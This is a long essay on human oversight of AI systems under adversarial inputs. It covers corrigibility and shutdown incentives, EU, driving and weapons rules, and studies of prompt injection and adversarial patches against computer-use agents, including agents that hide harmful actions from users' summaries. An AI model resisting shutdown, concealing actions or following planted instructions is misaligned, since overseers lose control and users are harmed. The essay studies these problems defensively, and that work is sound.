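"The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" assumes that the person and the assistant both understand how their observations relate to the facts. An adversarial input breaks this assumption. Suppose an attacker makes modern code look like legacy code to the assistant. The assistant runs the code without asking and crashes a computer that has version 1.0. The computer's owner would have refused if the assistant had asked.

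If the attacker instead shows the owner a false version number, the assistant correctly recognises that the code is modern and waits for approval. The owner, who believes the computer runs version 2.0, approves the code, and the computer crashes. Asking for approval protects against the assistant's error in the first attack but not the owner's error in the second.

If an operator learns about the world only through the system's summary, the system already knows everything the operator knows, so a perfectly rational system would gain nothing by asking for approval. The display therefore needs to show the operator the raw camera image as well as the system's label for it.

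### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, even when its goals would normally give it a reason to resist. For an agent with a shutdown button, they set out five requirements. It should

- shut down when someone presses the button;
- have no incentive to prevent the press;
- have no incentive to cause the press;
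- build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The second and third requirements are hard to meet together. If the agent expects 100 points from its normal work and only 10 for shutting down when told to, it has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If shutting down earned 200 points, the agent would have a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving dangerously.

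Soares and colleagues examine a method called utility indifference, which adds a correction to the shutdown reward so that the agent expects the same total whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. In the first case the correction is 90 points. The agent then has no reason to give up anything to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down after a press because the correction is the same whatever it does next.

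Their main objection to this method is that it gives the agent no reason to preserve its ability to shut down. An agent that writes control software for heavy machinery will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey the stop button, because the correction cancels any loss this causes after a shutdown command. The agent can therefore obey the button perfectly while the machines it started keep running.

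The method can also reward strange behaviour. Suppose the agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin earns it 5 points on average. But suppose the agent builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The agent values every plan by what happens when nobody presses the button, so it values this plan at 10 points. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news".

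Utility indifference does not help a person who has seen false data. An indifferent agent won't use resources to deceive its operator about whether to press the button, but it also won't use them to correct a false display that affects the same decision. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Carey and Everitt (2023) later added the requirement that the agent keep a human informed enough to request shutdown when that would be beneficial. A misled agent may fail this requirement because it hasn't detected that its information is wrong.

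*Corrigibility Transformation* also objects that the off-switch game assumes an agent that already tries to serve human interests, and that building one is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts correction. It reports that this meets four of the five requirements, and that an extension covers any agents that the modified agent builds. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes making shutdown the agent's final goal, so that an agent that gained control of its own off switch would use it. It argues that the risk that such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down is not so serious.

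### How much deference should cost

Philosophers disagree about how strong an agent's reason to resist shutdown is likely to be. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley. The theorem shows that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome without a shutdown will try to prevent one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has interfered with the shutdown button.

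Thorstad compares the agent with his dog, which would rather eat something unpleasant it has found but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise generally prefer to keep working but prefer to stop when someone asks. He also considers the existing experiments weak evidence of a widespread tendency to resist shutdown, and argues that the proposed solutions reduce performance too much to be adopted without better evidence that they are needed.

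Evidence that AI systems rarely resist shutdown in ordinary tests does not show how they will behave under attack. The misled system in the worked example has no general preference for staying on, and it waits for its supervisor under normal conditions. It bypasses its supervisor only because an adversarial input gave it a false estimate about one action.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a rule that does not depend on this estimate. The agent receives separate scores for deferring to the person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer.

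In the worked example, the misled system gains 0.46 points by acting instead of waiting. Under Nayebi's rule, waiting scores +1 for deference and acting scores −1, a difference of 2. If task payoffs lie between −50 and +50 and the task has a weight of 1, deference must have a weight of more than 50. Acting then loses more than 100 points on deference and can gain at most 100 on the task, so the system waits whether it is 90% or 99.9% confident.

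Nayebi proves that this holds in a single decision even when the person is imperfect and the person and the agent see different things. He extends the guarantee to longer tasks and to agents that learn the five scores approximately, as long as the average error is small. A small average error gives less protection during an attack than it seems to, because the model can still be badly wrong on inputs an attacker has designed.

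The requirement to tell the truth has a similar limit. Nayebi defines it by comparing the agent's statements with both the state of the world and what the agent has observed. An agent whose camera has been fooled can honestly report that a blocked road is clear. The person then receives false data from a system that was built to be truthful but cannot detect the error.

Nayebi also shows that an agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good. To guarantee a benefit on average, he adds the condition that the person switches the agent off whenever the available information implies that acting is worse than stopping. A person who doesn't allow for false data will not meet this condition during an attack. If the display shows a clear road, she may approve the journey, and the system will have deferred to her as designed. To refuse, she would need evidence from outside the system, such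 as a view of the road or a call from someone beside it.

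## What laws and standards require of human overseers

The main rules on high-risk AI, automated driving and weapons focus on whether a person understands the system and can stop it. Lawmakers could also require companies to give overseers a source of evidence that does not depend on the AI system.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a 2024 regulation that puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices, recruitment, border control and critical infrastructure. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate",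 to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

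*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that oversight personnel should be able to do these things. Article 14 itself requires the provider to make them possible. A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

| Condition for override | What Article 14 covers | What it leaves open |
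|---|---|---|
| Perceptible sign | Monitoring for anomalies | Whether an attack has to produce a sign |
| Attention | Monitoring and awareness of automation bias | Workload and length of shifts |
| Judgement | Understanding the system's limits and interpreting its output | How often overseers have to be right |
| Time | Nothing specific | How long an overseer needs to act |
| Working command | Reversing an output and stopping the system | Whether the command bypasses the part under attack |

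Suppose a company sells a program that reads mammograms, with a manual on its limits, a warning about automation bias, a saliency map, a button for rejecting the result and an off switch. On paper, this covers every point in the list. If faint noise then makes the program miss a cancer, nothing on the radiologist's screen looks unusual. The readers in the Nottingham experiment were free to disagree with the tool, yet they often followed it when it missed a cancer.

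Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but does not require that they resist it. This makes the provision especially easy to satisfy without improving oversight, since wrong advice can mislead even physicians trained in AI. Having overseers record their own judgement before seeing the system's answer might help more, but Article 14 does not mention it.

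Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule could stop an attack that makes the system match two visibly different faces, because each checker can compare the pictures. It would help much less if the attacker had altered the stored picture, since both checkers would see the same false evidence. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the rule on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate.

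### Adversarial examples in Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes of unexpected outputs from natural ones. Article 15 of the Act makes a similar division, with one paragraph on errors and faults, for which it suggests backup or fail-safe plans, and another on attacks. An overseer often can't tell whether a fault or an attack has occurred.

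Neither article expressly requires that an overseer be able to notice a silent attack, but a regulator could argue that the two together imply it. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those in Article 15. An adversarial input that gets past the technical defences is such a risk, and a misread scan is arguably an anomaly. If no overseer could ever detect the attack, people can hardly oversee the system "effectively".

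A provider could answer that Article 15 calls for technical solutions, so a detector that blocks suspicious inputs is enough even if it never alerts a person. The provider could add that overseers can't reasonably be expected to notice an infrared attack when they can't see infrared light. A duty to make every attack noticeable would also be nearly impossible to meet, because robust detectors are so hard to build.

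A realistic, narrower duty could require providers to show the overseer the original input beside the system's interpretation of it, pass on the detector's alarms, and offer a second source of information where one exists. The Act already connects human oversight and cybersecurity in one place, Article 13, which requires the instructions for use to state the tested level of robustness and cybersecurity and any known circumstances that could reduce it. This helps overseers learn beforehand that the system is vulnerable, but it doesn't reveal an attack in progress.

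A company may also handle its cybersecurity and human oversight duties through different procedures. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that a system that meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers them. Security engineers can therefore meet these requirements without finding out whether the overseer would notice a successful attack.

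### Dates, guidelines and missing standards

These duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems now apply in two stages:

- from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration;
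- from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay mainly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision and assessment. The standards could define "effectively" in terms a company can measure, such as a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply on those dates even if the standards are late again.

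Systems already in use may be exempt from the duties for much longer. According to Legal 500, the Act covers a high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though different terms apply to systems for public authorities. A hospital could buy a scan-reading program in early 2028 and still be using it several years later without Articles 14 and 15 applying to it.

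Official guidance so far mainly concerns which systems are high-risk. After several delays, the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and further guidelines on how to meet the requirements are to follow. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, putting a person in charge does not take a system out of the high-risk category, so a company can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by adding a reviewer.

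The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of safety components, one of the categories of AI in regulated products that can count as high-risk. A component's intended purpose must now be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only assists users or adds convenience does not qualify. A voice assistant that unlocks a front door would therefore probably not be a safety component, even though a hidden command could make it let in a burglar.

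### Handover requests in automated driving

Cars are mostly outside Articles 14 and 15 too. EU law on vehicle approval is listed in Section B of Annex I, and for most purposes the Act does not apply directly to systems under that section. The EU will in time add corresponding requirements to the laws on those products. Until then, the more detailed rules on human override in cars come from the United Nations.

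UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping systems. These drive the car on motorways and similar roads while the driver does other things but stays ready to take over. A later amendment raised the systems' maximum speed from 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

When the system detects a situation it can't handle, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take control. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the request unless the vehicle or the system has a severe failure. In this manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

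Ten seconds is four times the takeover time that most attack studies assume. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time and needs another 160 or so to stop. This margin is reasonable if the system is still driving safely, for example when it has detected roadworks well ahead.

An adversarial input can prevent the countdown from starting. The system issues a transition demand only when it recognises a problem, and it does not recognise one when a road patch imitates a bend in the lane. Because the driver is allowed to look away, they are less able to catch the error than a driver who has to watch the road. Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking and head movements. Those checks show that the driver is awake and in the seat, but they do not show whether the driver has seen the lane.

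The driver can override the system at any time by steering or braking firmly enough, but the system may reduce or suppress input that it detects would cause an imminent collision. This protects against a panicked jerk of the wheel, but it could block a correct override if an attack has made the system detect an obstacle that isn't there.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers assistance systems that require the driver to stay engaged. Most of the attack experiments on cars involved this type of system. The car must monitor the driver's engagement and warn the driver when it lapses. This improves attention, but that alone does not help a driver who has too little time to react.

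### Human judgement over weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

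The directive does not define "appropriate". US officials have said in international talks that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a person does not have to control the weapon by hand. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. The commander may then decide before the enemy has shown the weapon anything misleading, and there may be no one able to correct the weapon's error afterwards.

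The directive's testing requirements address opponents more explicitly than the EU's articles do. Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take practicable countermeasures, which would include adversarial patches. The operator's interface must be easy for trained people to understand, show the weapon's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These provisions help the operator judge the situation and give the command, but the directive sets no minimum for how often an operator must notice that an enemy has deceived the weapon.

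A weapon that can't complete an attack as its commander intended must break it off or ask for further instructions. Like the transition demand in a car, this depends on the weapon detecting the problem. If a pattern on a roof makes it classify a bus as a military truck, nothing triggers it to stop or ask. The directive is also departmental policy rather than a statute, so the department can rewrite it. It requires senior officials to review some weapons, but the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

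International rules are less developed. Since 2023, a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Its 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is about as flexible as the American wording. The group can only make recommendations, and because it works by consensus, a single state can block a text. Only the convention's member states can decide to negotiate a binding agreement under it, and their review conference is due in November 2026.

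### Securing the oversight process

All of these rules treat the overseer as a safeguard. Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, propose that organisations also treat oversight as a system that needs securing. Their example is an eye clinic where doctors check diagnoses that an AI system suggests from retinal scans.

For access control, Ditz and colleagues separate the privileges of users, the AI system, overseers and management, and they count the right to intervene as a privilege. A doctor overseeing the AI system must have a higher privilege level than the system. If an attacker raised the system to the doctor's level, the system could overwrite the doctor's corrections.

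Training prepares overseers for attempts to manipulate them. For example, an attacker posing as the IT department might e-mail a doctor to ask for a password. Staff can practise with simulated phishing e-mails and role play. They also need a procedure for reporting threats, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and clear rules on conflicts of interest.

Monitoring relies on an intrusion detection system, which collects and stores data from computers and the network and analyses it for signs of a break-in, such as someone using a doctor's login from an unfamiliar place. In red teaming, an independent group attacks the whole arrangement with the methods of real attackers and repeats the attacks as the software changes.

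These measures protect the overseer's account, commands and loyalty better than they protect the overseer's understanding of the facts. Ditz and colleagues describe a patient who wears contact lenses that look normal to the staff but mislead the AI system. This attack involves no stolen password or network intrusion, so access control and intrusion detection would not stop it. The proposed training covers phishing, coercion and bribery, but not odd scans. Of the four measures, only red teaming is likely to reveal the weakness, and only if the testers think to try such an attack. Ditz and colleagues call their list a minimum and leave testing how well the measures work to future research.

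### Testing human review like any other control

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that a company should not assume human review works just because it is in place, as it would not assume this of a firewall. In an ordinary penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find out what a real attacker could do. The paper would also count a test attack as successful if it makes the AI behave in a way that defeats the system's purpose, even when nobody breaks into a computer.

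They illustrate this with an assistant that summarises alerts for a company's security analysts, suggests how serious each one is, and needs human approval for destructive actions. An attacker with no access to the company plants a sentence in a web page or log entry instructing automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms. The assistant reads the sentence and downgrades a serious incident. The analyst keeps full authority to overrule the assistant, but may never look at an incident it has placed at the bottom of the list.

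In the proposed test, testers first define failure, such as a serious incident that falls below the threshold for escalation or a summary that leaves out evidence of a break-in. They run a known alert without the planted text to confirm the assistant handles it correctly, then run it with the text many times, because the model's answers vary. They record the model version, settings, retrieved pages and final decision so others can repeat the test.

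Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that human confirmation is a stronger control when the reviewer has independent evidence, knows where the information came from, and has the time and authority to challenge the AI. They suggest comparing the security assistant's summaries with the structured data in the original alert. This would give the analyst a second view of the incident, although an attacker who controls some of those fields could still make that view misleading.

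Their argument is conceptual, and they name testing human reviewers under attack as an open research problem. Sample size is one difficulty. If reviewers catch all 20 attacks in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would have to catch about 300 in a row to show that they miss fewer than 1%. Reviewers also shouldn't know which cases are tests, because they may look harder than usual if they do.

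A test of this kind would still supply the measure of "effective" oversight that the laws leave out. The measure could be the share of planted attacks that ordinary staff catch at their normal workload and within the time available. A regulator could then compare a hospital's reviewers with a bank's, or find out whether a new screen had helped.

### Blaming the person who could not intervene

Critics of mandatory oversight object that it can do harm even when it doesn't prevent accidents. Once a law or contract names a human overseer, investigators can blame that person for an accident, even one they could not have stopped. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

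Adversarial inputs make it more likely that overseers will be wrongly blamed, because these inputs often leave little trace. Suppose a patch on the road steers a car out of its lane and rain later washes the patch away. The car's log may show that the software and steering wheel worked and the driver did nothing. An investigator who doesn't know about the attack could easily conclude that the driver was careless. Stolen logins create the same problem in an office. Ditz and colleagues observe that whatever an attacker does with an overseer's credentials looks like the overseer's own action.

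Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a well-designed duty also makes the company responsible. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for ensuring that people can effectively oversee the system, so if an overseer had no sign of the error, or no time to act, that is evidence that the provider may have broken the law. Such an overseer would also have an excuse under Sterz and colleagues' account of moral responsibility. Removing the overseer would also remove the chance to catch the errors that people can see.

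The reply is persuasive only if someone can show what the overseer was able to do. After an accident, a company has an incentive to cite its stop button and training course, and the overseer may be unable to prove that neither would have helped. Test results from before the accident would make that easier to prove. If attentive drivers had failed to correct the same kind of swerve in 95 of 100 trials, it would be hard to call one more failure negligence. Article 14 does not expressly require such trials, and a company that expects bad results has little incentive to run them.

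## Supervising agents that use computers

Researchers have begun to run trials of this kind on people who oversee AI agents. These overseers are usually ordinary users, not trained operators, who have asked an agent to sort invoices, book a trip or install a program. A computer-use agent does the work by reading screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. It can use almost any program that a person can, including programs that send money or delete files.

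### How hostile content reaches the agent

The agent works in a loop. Software takes a screenshot and passes it to a model that interprets images and text, along with the user's task and a record of earlier steps. The model replies with an instruction such as "click here" or "type this". A program called a parser converts the reply into a mouse or keyboard action, the computer carries it out, and the software takes another screenshot. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, describe one round in roughly this form:

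reply = model(screenshot, task, history)

action = parser(reply)

new state = environment(old state, action)

An attacker who controls a picture or comment on a web page controls part of the screenshot, and the effect can carry through all three steps.

A screenshot of an e-mail program may contain menus written by the developer, a message from a colleague and a message from a stranger. The model receives all of them as pixels in one picture, with no label to show who wrote what. Agents that work through structured tools have an advantage because they receive each piece of data separately, so software can record its origin. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) point out in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that actions are as ambiguous as screenshots. The same click may press the program's own button or one that an attacker has put on the page, so a safety check cannot judge a click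 by its type alone.

Hostile content can be a written instruction, as in indirect prompt injection, or an adversarial patch with no readable words. Liu and colleagues tested patches on web pages they controlled. They combined 15 harmful goals, such as copying a private key or deleting a folder, with two kinds of page and four harmless tasks, and ran all 120 combinations on five open agents.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 600 |
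|---|---|
| The model's reply contained the planted command | 507 (84.5%) |
| The parser accepted it as an action | 282 (47.0%) |
| The computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted | 122 (20.3%) |

Attacks succeeded completely between 0% and 55.8% of the time, depending on the agent. The agent at 0% produced the planted command every time and was protected only because it then clicked in the wrong places.

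Some agents ran the planted command and then carried on with the user's task. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file to the attacker's folder, and went back to installing the program the user wanted. A user who checked only whether the program was installed would have found nothing wrong. Opening a terminal would not have looked suspicious either, because the harmless tasks also required a terminal.

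These models were small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues tailored each patch to the model under attack. In a control test, a patch lost all effect when they moved it to other positions on the page. The experiment therefore shows that an attack can leave the user's task intact, but not how often this would happen with a large commercial agent.

Other attacks are even harder to notice. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) altered one product photograph in a mock online shop by at most 8 levels per colour value. Agents choosing among five products picked that product 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20% when its photograph was unaltered. The photograph still shows the real product and the agent does what the user asked, so a person watching would see an ordinary purchase. The researchers needed full access to a model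 to design the attack, but it also worked on agents that other developers had adapted from the same model.

### A competition that scored concealment

Users often read only an agent's final reply, so an attacker has a reason to keep signs of the attack out of that reply. In March 2026, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, which reports the results of a public competition that scored concealment as well as harm. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

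In one of the 41 scenarios, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. An instruction planted in a marketing e-mail makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks complete, so the user has no reason to open the inbox.

A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model graded the final reply, including how well it hid the attack. Both checks counted in 32 scenarios, only the action check in seven, and only the reply check in two, so not all of the 8,648 successes show that the agent hid the attack.

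Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the eight scenarios with computer-use agents, the rate averaged 3.13%, but was 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The two models also differed in how often a harmful action stayed hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the attacker's requirements in about 53% of those. When Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action, its reply met the requirements about 24% of the time. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded less often, and those that produced the harmful action were more likely to leave a clue in the reply.

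Participants knew more than a real attacker usually would, because they saw the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time. Attackers can also reuse a successful attack. The 44 collected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

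All 13 models date from 2025, and some newer ones resist attacks better. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because participants had developed some of the attacks against the older one.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein tested models from later in 2026 on ten tasks that they considered hard, using Anthropic's computer-use service with its default safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by sending a sales report to an impersonator whose address resembled a colleague's. A model that resists all ten attacks could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

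In a larger test by the same researchers, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna fell for 38.5% of attacks in 65 tasks. The agent was a simple research program without added protection, so the result is better evidence about unprotected agents than about how OpenAI's model compares with Anthropic's.

### What people approve

The most common human safeguard is a confirmation prompt. Before a consequential action, such as sending a file, the agent pauses for the user to approve or refuse. Approval helps only if the computer then carries out the same action that was shown on the screen.

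Even an accurate permission prompt can omit what makes an action harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, but the prompt does not show what the file contains.

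The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
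| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, a sentence above the buttons stated what the action would do given the earlier steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The further gain from arranging them may be due to chance, because the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the rearranged version.

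Volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests even with the best prompt, although reviewing was their only job and half of the requests were harmful. A user at work sees far more prompts and far fewer attacks. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), some users face hundreds of prompts in a session. At 33 seconds each, 300 prompts would take nearly three hours.

Many users avoid reviewing each action by approving everything in advance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with some overlap. Because the sample includes only reported problems, it doesn't show how common automatic approval is in normal use.

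Users who answer approval prompts may stop reading them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Their past approvals are therefore poor evidence of what they want, and a system that uses them to grant future permissions may be relying on approvals given out of fatigue.

Refusing an agent's request may not stop an attack either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way to finish the task after a refusal. A user who suspects an attack therefore needs to stop the agent, not just refuse one action.

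Companies have tried several ways to reduce the burden of supervision, and each has a drawback. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Users see fewer prompts, but if they approve a plan before the agent opens a web page, they cannot take account of what the page contains. An "always allow" button saves time by expanding the agent's permissions, often without the user noticing. A sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can act freely, limits the damage only if someone has configured it correctly.

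*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in the commercial agents it reviewed, the only alternative to asking the user was often to have another language model check the actions. Users may have little or no control over this model. It does not get tired, but an attacker may be able to mislead it too, as with other detectors.

### Watching the agent and reading its log

A user can also watch the session and take over when something looks wrong. This puts the user on the loop, with little time to act. Suppose an agent that takes one action every three seconds opens a terminal, then types and runs a planted command in a single action. The user has three seconds to react to the terminal and can't see the command until it runs. If the task needs a terminal anyway, the user has no reason to step in before then.

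A user who takes over afterwards can undo only some kinds of harm. They can restore a deleted folder from a backup, but they can't undo the theft of a private key and have to replace it everywhere it is used. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show users whether an action can be undone, which would help them decide where to focus their attention.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing an agent on pages with dark patterns, designs that push users into choices against their interests. Participants did some tasks themselves and supervised an agent in others, where letting the playback continue counted as approval. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid the manipulative designs but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. Unlike many adversarial inputs, dark patterns are visible to people.

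People do much worse when they are not expecting an attack. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, asked 303 participants to do realistic tasks using agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Although 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could perceive the risks of AI, only 8.6% perceived the attacks and 2.7% identified them correctly.

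Hossain's volunteers refused between 45% and 76% of harmful requests, depending on the prompt. The two studies measured different things, but their results probably differ partly because Hossain's volunteers knew from the prompt when to make a decision, while Li's participants were concentrating on their work. Technical experts were more susceptible in some of Li's scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and focused less on the content. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the task and take little effort to check.

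Programmers' attention can fade quickly, as Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) show in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people write Python programs with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, visibly broken or silently wrong, meaning it had a defect but passed the automatic checks.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. As in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, the researchers planted the errors themselves rather than using adversarial inputs.

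Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. These numbers are small, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. Still, the difference suggests that a single good result may be enough to make a supervisor relax.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants spent almost twice as long on the defects they fixed as on those they didn't (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), and spent a larger share of that time not typing. Software that measured attention by keyboard activity would therefore have rated the better overseers as less attentive.

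After the session, the user can read the agent's log, which may be the only place that would show that the assistant in the competition had marked the deadline e-mail as read. But in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies of a computer-use agent, participants missed small but important errors in a long log of steps and summaries. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) notes that a new display meant to help those participants find errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

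*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also describes a comparison of ways to supervise computer-use agents. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on users' ability to correct them. If that holds generally, preventing an agent from attempting harmful actions is more useful than helping users catch them.

### Separating the planner from untrusted content

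One way to protect an agent from adversarial inputs is to split it into a privileged model, which plans and acts but never reads anything a stranger could have written, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted content but cannot act.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025 for agents with structured tools, builds on this idea. As Seip, Markovinović and Hein describe it, the privileged model writes the plan at the start of the task, and the quarantined model then reads e-mails or web pages and supplies the values the plan needs. A planted instruction cannot add a step to the plan because the privileged model never reads it.

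The attacker may still be able to change a value. If the plan is to find a colleague's address in an e-mail and send a report to it, an attacker who supplies a different address can redirect the report without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore tracks which values came from untrusted sources and blocks consequential actions that use them. It also restricts the quarantined model's answers to a requested type, such as a date or an e-mail address. This keeps out free text, but a lookalike address would still pass.

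CaMeL-CUA extends the design to computer use. Its planner has to write the plan without ever seeing the screen. One typical run failed because the plan called for clicking a link that wasn't clickable. When a task depends on information from the screen, the system may have to ask the user for confirmation, which brings back the fatigue it was supposed to avoid.

### Limiting what an agent may combine

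Hossain and colleagues take a different approach, which limits what the agent may do with information it has already read. Their monitor records where each file came from. If an agent builds a new file from several others, the record for the new file includes the sources of all of them:

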